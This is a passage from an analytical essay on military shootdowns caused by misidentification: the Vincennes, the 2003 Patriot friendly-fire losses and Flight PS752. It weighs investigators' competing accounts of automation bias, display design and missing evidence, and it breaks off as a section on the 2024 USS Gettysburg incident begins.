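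This accounts for the direction of the error, since a diving aircraft fitted the story of an attack better than a climbing one. However, the specialists reached their view after the event, and it doesn't establish how a rising altitude came to be reported as falling. Fogarty's team also considered simpler mechanisms. The coordinator may have mixed up altitude with distance, which was falling, or he may have called out distances that others heard as altitudes. Memory probably added to the confusion. Several witnesses remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and in one case the investigators traced that figure to the wreckage, which fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

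Psychologists who testified to a House committee that October emphasised that people read ambiguous evidence as what they already expect to see. That fits the stray IFF reply and the aircraft's position in the corridor, but it fits the altitude less well, because a number on a readout is hardly ambiguous to someone who looks at it.

The false account persisted after the engagement. The ship's report to headquarters described a descending aircraft, and Crowe at first gave the public a similar account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its corridor. It was actually climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

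### The other aircraft numbered 4474

Rogers offers a different explanation for the reported descent. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner's track 4474, but the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and adopted 4131 without alerting the operators. The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign the freed number, 4474, to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship, HMS Manchester, passed that track to the Vincennes.

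By Rogers's account, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was 20 miles away. An operator typed in the number and brought up the A-6, which was descending and accelerating. Aegis would then have given accurate data on the A-6, and everyone who heard it would have applied it to the airliner.

The tapes support part of this account. At about 10:22 someone at a fire-control console called up track 4474, the A-6, for five seconds. It was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. One operator later remembered the approaching aircraft at 12,000 feet, though the airliner was at 8,400, and others remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, though it was flying at about 380. These memories match the A-6 much better than the airliner.

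Dotterway tested the idea by comparing 15 recorded readings with 18 remembered ones. She used correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Recorded altitude rose steadily with time (0.98), while remembered altitude tended to fall (−0.49). Among the recorded readings, the correlation between altitude and distance was only −0.29, but removing the reading for track 4474 changed it to −0.997. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought.

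Her statistics show that the reading for 4474 belonged to another aircraft, which was already clear from its distance of 110 miles, but they don't show that the crew's false reports came from that reading. A single five-second look could have started the belief in a descent, but it does not explain why people kept reporting lower altitudes until the launch. Scenario fulfillment could explain the continued reports, so the two accounts are compatible. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle.

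The tapes show the airliner's path, its IFF replies and the change of track number. They also show that somebody called up track number 4474, but not who asked for it or who heard the answer, because nobody recorded the crew's internal voice circuit. The investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their consoles, so the evidence that neither man checked the altitude is their own testimony. Much of the evidence about when the reports of a descent began is also testimony.

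### The same aircraft seen from the Sides

The Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the airliner with its own radar and IFF equipment. Its crew saw the airliner climbing and replying in Mode III. They also heard the Vincennes's crew call it an F-14, but two operators judged it to be a "Haj" flight, the sailors' name for this regular Iran Air service. The two operators remembered telling the officer who directed their ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it. Another man on the Sides described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

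The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Part of his reasoning would have applied even to a real F-14, which he considered a limited danger to ships. He also noted that the aircraft was emitting no radar signals and would pass his ship at a distance. However, it was steadily approaching the Vincennes on a constant bearing, and the Vincennes was fighting gunboats while the Sides was not. The captain of the Sides therefore had an easier decision, and his correct judgement does not prove that he would have made it in Rogers's place.

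The two operators are better evidence that a crew could resist the false label, because they had already heard it when they identified the aircraft. According to Rogers, nobody passed the Sides's assessment to the Vincennes. The data link carried the track's number, position and altitude between the ships, but the operators could only share their doubts by voice. No other American unit could help, because neither the frigate Elmer Montgomery, which was closer to the Vincennes, nor a radar aircraft from the carrier USS Forrestal detected the airliner.

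### Whether the right altitude would have saved the airliner

Crowe thought that neither the false identification nor the reported descent was critical. He reasoned that the track would still have been an assumed enemy without the F-14 label, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crist thought that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's view was closer to Crist's. He thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

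Crowe is right that a climb did not prove the aircraft was civilian. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes and replied in Mode III, so an F-14 could have produced the same readings. But Rogers had already waited once because some evidence was missing, and a correct altitude might have made him wait again. He had little time to wait, since he wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles.

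Proof that the aircraft was civilian would have had to come from outside the ship's sensors. The airliner was talking to air traffic controllers, but each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies. Ships kept that radio on the distress channel, and changing its preset frequency could take an hour. Visibility was eight to ten miles, so lookouts could not have identified the aircraft in time. The orders treated an unidentified aircraft from Iran as an enemy, so the lack of proof counted against the airliner.

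### TADMUS and the redesign of the display

After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis control room, Crowe recommended putting vital data on the large screens and studying how those screens could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist suggested that the Navy measure how stress affects crews in simulated battles.

In 1990 the Navy began a research programme on team training and displays called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a prototype display that showed a track's history together with the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. On the Vincennes, such a display would have shown the aircraft climbing when a petty officer reported that it was diving. The researchers reported that, in simulated scenarios, experienced officers who used the prototype picked out important contacts earlier and needed fewer exchanges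 to clarify the situation. Fewer exchanges save time, but they are an uncertain measure of error detection, because one more question about the altitude could have exposed the mistake on the Vincennes.

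## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Unlike on the Vincennes, the computer itself supplied the false information by displaying a missile where there was none.

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a van where two people watch the screens. A battalion command post coordinates the batteries. In 2003 the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal.

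### What the two modes left to the crew

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, Patriot's software identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide.

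The crew saw the result as a symbol on a map display. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) explains that an officer checked the identification and decided whether to engage, while an assistant helped with the track data and fired. They could call up a track's history and a missile's predicted impact point, and draw on other sources, such as radar aircraft, if those were working.

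In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats but a person must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He objects that Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and objects are harder to identify, and that its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

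The Army at first told units not to use the Patriot's automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched it on. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. By 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

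### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles picked it up. The descent met the broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the crew. The crew queried its IFF and got no reply. They fired, and their missile struck the aircraft at about 18,000 feet.

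The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen could not know that they needed the special procedure for returning without IFF. Ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start and it worked, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

The missile symbol, the course and the lack of a reply all agreed, but the lack of a reply was not separate evidence. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented the missile classification, so the crew learned almost nothing new from the lack of a reply once they had seen the symbol.

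Other information did contradict the label, though little of it was easy to reach:

| Evidence against a missile | Could the crew reach it? |
|---|---|
| The rest of the flight path, which would probably have changed the classification | Yes, by waiting, but a real missile would have kept coming |
| The wider air picture at battalion headquarters | Only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, because their own communications equipment was still in transit from the US |
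| A reply in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | No, because the battery had not loaded the codes |
| The Tornado's published return procedure, which it was following | Unclear; the procedure took no account of where the Patriot batteries were |
| Knowledge of which missiles Iraq had | Their training had concentrated on generic threats |

Even the Mode 1 codes might not have helped, since a power failure could have disabled that mode too. The board still counted the lack of these codes as one of eight contributory factors. It thought a better view of the wider situation would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

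According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the whole engagement and the final decision, but neither source says so. The board's figure is safer to use because the board had witness statements from both countries.

American investigators put more weight on the aircraft's equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the transponder failure led to the misidentification. Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and it found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

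On 24 or 25 March, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar because he believed that it belonged to an enemy missile battery and had targeted him. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

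On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of what happened on the ground. One Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

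But the reports were not fully independent. Both batteries used Patriot radars and software, so a design weakness could produce the same error in both, and the command post relied on what the batteries sent it. Although the three units agreed, none of them had made an outside check.

Central Command and Hawley give different accounts of the launch. According to Central Command, the command post had to act quickly against what it thought was a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's finding that the post violated proper procedures when it ordered the battery to launch status. Hawley writes that the post's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

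They also disagree about what the radar had detected. According to Central Command, the batteries misclassified the aircraft, but the published summary did not explain how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. Hawley's account avoids that problem because he attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, not to a real missile or aircraft. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, has its own seeker for the last part of its flight. In his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18 that happened to be there. He does not explain how two batteries reported the same missile, unless the interference affected both.

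Both kinds of error occurred during the war, according to Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with Patriot units. In a press account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he recalled that the system sometimes reported ballistic missiles where nothing was flying and sometimes misidentified American aircraft as missiles. He also recalled seeing a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" as the operators stared at their screens.

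The evidence that could have exposed the error depends on which account is correct. If the software misclassified the aircraft, the track's speed should have looked wrong for a ballistic missile, and air controllers could in principle have identified two F/A-18s on their way home. If interference created the track, knowing where the F/A-18s were would not have ruled out a missile nearby. The lack of a detected launch would have been better evidence, because other sensors normally helped to detect launches. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the operators could have obtained either kind of information in time. The batteries' firing mode was easier to check, because the director was already in contact with them and could have asked.

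An Army board later decided there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The public accounts do not identify the evidence, and there was very little time to act on it. White's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son reported seeing the launches. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

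### Eleven engagements

According to Hawley, US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. The Tornado was therefore the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile. This supports the British board's view that the criteria for that classification should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

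The 18% friendly-fire figure is a share of engagements. As a share of flights, the shootdowns were much rarer, at about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in the same 30 days, and two ended in shootdowns. But there were so few real missiles that even a tiny error rate could make a large share of missile labels wrong. If the software mislabelled one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. The true proportion is unknown, because the 11 engagements leave out false tracks that nobody fired at.

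The panel also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine ballistic-missile engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. Trusting the label served the crews well in those cases, and a crew that stopped to question every label might have let a missile through.

### How the Army taught its crews to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the shootdowns had happened. He worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and their absolute trust in automation. His request led to the Patriot Vigilance project, in which Hawley's team read the investigation reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

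Hawley traces the problem to the system's designers, who automated what they could and left the rest to operators without working out what that would involve or whether people could do it. A series of operational tests then showed that the software misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix this in later versions, and training, tactics and procedures did not reflect the test results. Users still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

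Success in 1991 strengthened that belief. The culture of Patriot units, in words Hawley quotes, favoured "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised what the Army's board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills", and passed evaluations by performing them correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions in the van and the battalion command post. By the time the war began, crews were good at routines but had little practice in judging whether the system was wrong.

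Hawley's account explains how the Army came to have crews who were likely to accept a false label, but it does not reconstruct what the crews did in either incident. Hawley acknowledges this; Vane had not asked for another analysis of the incidents. Hawley also had a position to defend, since he had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the British board independently criticised training that taught crews to engage early, trust Patriot and recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

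The Defense Science Board gave as much attention to the information available to the crews as to their trust in the system. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Many exercises had already shown this problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had committed the resources to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks as people assumed they did. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion. The board thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

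The panel recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control over engagements. It also called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", meaning events the crew has not been warned about. Hawley quotes this passage from the classified report.

### What had changed by 2017

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, immediately forbade them to engage anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

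The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, but operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This addresses the problem in the F/A-18 case, where an order to get ready also removed the only barrier to firing. It would help less in a case like the Tornado's, where the Patriot crew might well have consented.

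In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger battalion command post, because it had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. Friendly-fire engagements were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, as were conditions that lead to them, such as lost connections and wrongly matched tracks. But the crews had not met their training objectives beforehand, so the result does not show how well the new arrangement would work with a properly trained crew.

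By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system was sometimes wrong. It had added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that people still left their posts before becoming proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. He had come to think that it was, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

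### Automation bias or too little to go on

Hawley attributes the shootdowns largely to automation bias, as do Kahn and her colleagues. Whether that is fair depends on what evidence each crew could have obtained in time.

For the Tornado, the lack of an outside check explains more. The Patriot crew had no working data link and no Mode 1 codes, and the aircraft did not answer in Mode 4. They might have got a voice message through the relay within a minute, but the British summary does not say whether they tried or how long it would have taken. Their best option was to wait for the flight path to change while what looked like a missile flew towards their radar. Training discouraged them from waiting, so the Army was partly responsible for the shortage of time. Still, even a more sceptical crew would have had little evidence to justify the risk of waiting.

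Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents a person confirmed an engagement in semi-automatic mode. If Hawley is right that the F/A-18 batteries were in automatic mode, they must mean the Tornado, which fits the British statement that the crew launched the missile. But Bertuccelli thought that both shootdowns had happened in automatic mode. Even a confirmation would show only that a person accepted the label, not that they ignored better evidence.

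Automation bias is a more plausible explanation in the F/A-18 case. The Army already knew from the Tornado shootdown that the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and the standby rule gave the command post a chance to question the label. Its staff instead treated matching reports from two Patriot batteries as confirmation. The Army board believed that enough contrary evidence existed, which also suggests bias, but outsiders don't know what that evidence was and can't judge whether the staff could have used it in time. However, if the director meant the order only to prepare the launchers, nobody had decided to fire. Excessive trust would then explain why the staff believed there was a missile, but the launch itself would have resulted from a misunderstanding about the firing mode.

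The explanations imply different remedies. Training can teach a crew to doubt a label, but a doubtful crew without a radio link or a second kind of sensor can only wait or guess. Better links would help, as long as crews used them to ask for different evidence rather than another unit's copy of the same track.

### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's use of Patriot favoured the machine's decisions, with automatic engagement as the default and training that consisted of drills. In the Navy, which favoured human decisions, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when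 Aegis is in an automatic mode.

The Army thought this arrangement worth copying, since the larger command post it tested in 2006 resembled the control room of an Aegis cruiser. But the comparison does not show that the Navy's approach makes friendly fire less likely. Kahn and colleagues give no friendly-fire rates for either system, and adding staff as the Navy does would not have given the isolated Patriot battery a radio link. They also quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns of faulty IFF equipment but adds that, if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this rule would probably have fired at the Tornado too.

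The Georgetown study acknowledges the Vincennes as evidence that human control can fail, and treats it as a case of people distrusting a machine that was right. Its claim that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian goes too far, because Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. The crew also trusted the stray military IFF reply too much. A later shootdown further weakens the case for the Navy's model. In December 2024, a month after the study appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. The investigation found that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

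## The misaligned launcher that shot down Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, about three minutes after it took off from Tehran's international airport. All 176 people aboard died. By Iran's account, the crew's launcher had the wrong direction for north, so an airliner climbing away from the airport in the southeast appeared on the screen in the southwest.

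The crew expected an attack from the southwest, where Iraq lies. Four hours earlier, Iran had fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American and allied troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and it expected the United States to strike back. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which is separate from the regular armed forces, placed mobile launchers around Tehran, and the airport stayed open.

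The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometres away. It normally has a crew of three or four.

### Every bearing turned by the same angle

A radar on a vehicle measures where an object is relative to the vehicle. To convert this into a compass bearing, the computer has to know which way the vehicle is facing. If its north reference is wrong by an angle δ, then for every object

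shown bearing = true bearing + δ

with 360 subtracted if the sum exceeds a full circle. The same angle is added to every course.

The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) put the error at 107 degrees. Iran's final report, in March 2021, changed this to 105. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the work of a forensic team of public servants, uses the later figure. Either one turns the southeast into the southwest:

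| At the moment of detection | True | Shown with an error of 107° | Shown with an error of 105° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing of the airliner from the launcher | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) | 248° (west-southwest) |
| Course of the airliner | 309° (northwest) | 56° (northeast) | 54° (northeast) |
| Angle between its course and a straight line to the launcher | 14° | 14° | 14° |

The text of Iran's first report gives the false course as 52 degrees, which a simple rotation cannot produce. In *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Binnie points out that the map in the same report gives 56 degrees.

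The last row of the table shows why the crew could not find the error by studying the tracks. The airliner was flying towards the launcher, about 14 degrees off a direct line, and the screen showed it doing the same. Its distance, height and speed were correct, and the distance between any two aircraft would also have been correct. Like the false meter readings that left no residual, the rotated picture was one that accurate equipment could have produced, if all the traffic had been rotated 107 degrees around the launcher.

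Firing a missile would not have exposed the error either. The Tor-M1's tracking radar guides the missile in flight, and the radar and missile share the launcher's frame of reference. The missile therefore flew to where the airliner was, even though the screen showed the wrong compass direction for it.

The aircraft's direction was the best reason to think it was harmless, since a plane coming from an open airport has an obvious explanation. The rotation removed that explanation by making the aircraft appear to come from where the crew expected an attack. On the Vincennes, expectation had shaped how people interpreted mostly accurate data, whereas here the false data already matched what the crew expected.

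### Forty-three seconds

Iran's two reports describe the same sequence, with times that differ by two or three seconds. These are the times in the final report, as the Government of Canada gives them:

| Local time | Event, by Iran's account |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moved the launcher 100 metres and did not realign it with north |
| 06:07 | The launcher went from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight PS752 took off |
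| 06:13:56 | The operator detected it |
| 06:14:19 | He reported the target to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through |
| 06:14:39 | He fired the first missile without approval |
| 06:14:56 | The missile detonated near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | He fired a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hit the ground |

The operator apparently took the airliner for a cruise missile, but the software may not have identified it as one. Military experts told the Canadian team that the main screen of such a system typically shows an unidentified object only as an icon. Unlike the Patriot crews, who saw a missile symbol, this operator probably had to work out for himself what the object was.

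The operator had 43 seconds between detection and firing. He reported the target after 23 seconds and waited another 20 for an answer. Three days after the shootdown, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh may have meant only the final choice, but his figure makes the decision sound more rushed than the logged times do.

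Hajizadeh also said that the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned all units. If those warnings were sent, the crew had received information from outside its own vehicle that supported the false picture.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization describes a chain of four errors: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. It argues that the airliner would have survived if any one of them had not happened. Unlike the others, the last error could have been prevented without anyone realizing that the situation picture was wrong. An operator who could not reach the coordination centre was not allowed to fire. Had he followed that rule, the airliner would have flown on even if he still believed a cruise missile was coming.

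The rule to wait for approval is hard to follow when a crew thinks it is under attack. Attackers usually try to destroy air-defence launchers first, so the operator may have feared being hit while he waited for an answer. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without approval. It thought commanders had probably delegated the authority to fire to a lower level than usual, but were very unlikely to have delegated it to him.

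### What could have exposed the error

The misalignment shifted every bearing by the same amount, so the crew needed the true bearing of only one object to calculate the error. If a controller had told them that an airliner was at 143 degrees while their screen showed it at 250, they could have worked out that the misalignment was 107 degrees.

The Government of Canada's team lists several kinds of information that could have helped the operator. Some would have revealed the rotation, and others would only have shown that the target was not a missile.

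| Information | What it could have shown | Whether the crew could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Height and climb | An aircraft gaining height | Probably, but nobody outside Iran knows how precisely this launcher displayed height |
| The airliner's transponder | A civil flight | Unknown; the launcher may have lacked suitable equipment |
| The launcher's television camera | Flashing anti-collision lights | Possibly, although it was dark and lights near the horizon can spoil the image |
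| The coordination centre | A flight that the military had approved | Only if the link worked |
| Earlier departures | Airliners that kept appearing on the wrong side | Only if the radar was on |

The aircraft's height and climb could have contradicted the label the operator chose, although they came from the same radar and so were not an outside check. They could not have revealed the rotation. A steady climb from near the ground is a poor fit for an incoming cruise missile, and a worse fit than it was for the fighter that the Vincennes's crew feared. Iran has not explained whether the operator looked at the height or how he interpreted it.

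Air traffic control received the airliner's transponder signals normally until the first missile detonated, but the launcher's crew may not have been able to read them. Experts told the Canadian team that Russian IFF equipment can send its queries in a different frequency band from the one civil transponders use. A civil airliner would not reply to those queries. The team could not establish whether this launcher had IFF equipment or, if it did, whether it was switched on.

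Some armies with older missile systems mark civil air lanes on their radar screens by hand. On a misaligned launcher, this could have made things worse at first, because the airliner would have appeared outside correctly marked lanes. The markings would have helped only if the crew noticed that all civil traffic appeared outside the lanes by the same angle.

The coordination centre was potentially the best check. Since about 04:00, the military had required its approval before any flight could start its engines, so that air defence would not mistake airliners for enemies. The military approved Flight PS752 about twenty minutes before the operator tried to report his target. Binnie suggests that the centre might therefore have noticed the misalignment if the message had arrived. This assumes that the operator was calling the office that approved flights, or at least one that received its information.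 The Canadian team could not find out where the launcher's command post fitted into this system, or whether anyone passed flight information down to it.

It is also unclear why the message failed. Hajizadeh blamed either a clogged network or jamming. Tehran's military prosecutor later said that nobody had found solid evidence of a cyberattack or of disruption to the defence network, and the Canadian team found no evidence of jamming. The team thought an overload was more likely, but noted that an overload should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not reported any such effect. The team could not confirm that the operator had tried to send a message at all.

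### Six hours or seven minutes

The Canadian team's most serious criticism is of the command post immediately above the launcher in the chain of command. The team concludes that the 105-degree misalignment "should have been obvious" to this post, and that the post very likely missed many chances to correct it.

A launcher misaligned by 105 degrees would place an aircraft 10 kilometres away about 16 kilometres from its true position. Anyone who compared the launcher's reports with an accurate picture of the same sky would have seen that it was reporting a target in empty sky and showing nothing at the airliner's actual position. A command post with poor radar coverage could still have mistaken the false target for a low-flying missile that only one launcher had detected. But several such reports in one night, all wrong by the same angle, would have been hard to explain except as a misalignment.

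The two countries disagree mainly about whether there were several reports. Hajizadeh said the launcher reached its position west of Tehran around midnight. Nine flights left the airport before PS752 that day, eight of them after Iran had fired its missiles at Iraq. The Canadian team thinks the crew probably operated the launcher for the whole six hours, detected these flights and asked their command post about them. If the launcher had been misaligned since it arrived, every one of these flights would have appeared to come from the wrong direction.

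If Iran's account is right that the misalignment arose at 04:54 and the launcher was on standby until 06:07, the crew had only about seven minutes to notice the false picture before the airliner appeared. The last arrival had been at 05:37 and the previous departure at 05:39, both during standby. Flight PS752 would therefore have been the first departure from the airport to appear on the misaligned screen, and the crew would have had no pattern to recognise. Experts agreed that standby would have made the misalignment harder to discover if it meant that the radar was off.

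The Canadian team gives two good reasons to doubt this version. Iran said that its air defences were on the highest alert, with fingers "hovering over buttons to fire", which is hard to reconcile with a launcher that sat on standby for more than an hour. Crews also do not normally need to realign the launcher after driving it 100 metres under its own power. Moving it on a trailer with the power off would explain the error better, but the team could not confirm that this had happened.

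The Canadian team does not explain why the crew fired at none of the earlier flights if the launcher had the wrong north all night. The team infers from the procedure Iran described that the crew very likely contacted the command post about those flights, but it presents no record of this. It also concludes that Iran tracked several targets without being able to tell airliners from threats. Perhaps the command post withheld permission to fire and the crew obeyed. The post may instead have recognised a target reported in the southwest as an airliner in the southeast, but then it must have matched the two despite the difference in direction, which should have revealed the error. The lack of earlier shots fits Iran's timeline more easily than the Canadian version.

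So it remains uncertain whether the crew had hours or only minutes to find the error. The charge against the command post depends on the same question. If the launcher sent no report before 06:14, and its only report never arrived, the post had little chance to see that the directions were wrong. It was still responsible for checking that a launcher beside an international airport had been set up properly.

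### What rests on Iran's word

Independent evidence is strong for the missiles but weak for the misalignment. Security cameras filmed two launches about 30 seconds apart, matching the times Iran gave, and photographs of debris are consistent with the Tor-M1's missile. The accounts of the misalignment angle, the move at 04:54, the standby period and the failed message all come from Iran. The Canadian team, which also had classified intelligence, judged a misalignment likely and found the available information consistent with one, but it took the 105-degree figure from Iran's final report.

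Iran was investigating its own armed forces. Its officials had denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and bulldozers cleared the crash site within hours. Attributing the shootdown to a series of mistakes by one operator also suits his superiors. The investigators excluded military activities from their inquiry, so their final report does not examine the operator's training, his supervision or what the rest of the crew was doing. The Canadian government also had an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to seek reparations, but its team still concluded that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown.

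Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the government departments behind the forensic report, had been more cautious three months earlier. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, called the misalignment "a plausible explanation for what happened" but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it. They also objected that Iran's report did not explain how the misalignment arose or why communication with the command centre failed.

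In July 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice, and in January 2024 they began separate proceedings before the council of ICAO, the UN aviation agency. The most useful evidence for either case would be the launcher's recordings, which could show when its radar was on and what the operator saw. Iran had not released them when the Canadian team reported.

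## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American fighters for cruise missiles and fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one aircraft moments after its two airmen had ejected, the second narrowly missed the other, and nobody died. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. They had an aircraft carrier and its escorts around them, whereas the crew that shot down Flight PS752, by Iran's account, could not reach anyone who might have corrected them.

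Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released the 152-page report in December 2025 with many of its conclusions blacked out. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* calls it the most heavily redacted of the four reports on the Truman's deployment released that day.

### A night that departed from the plan

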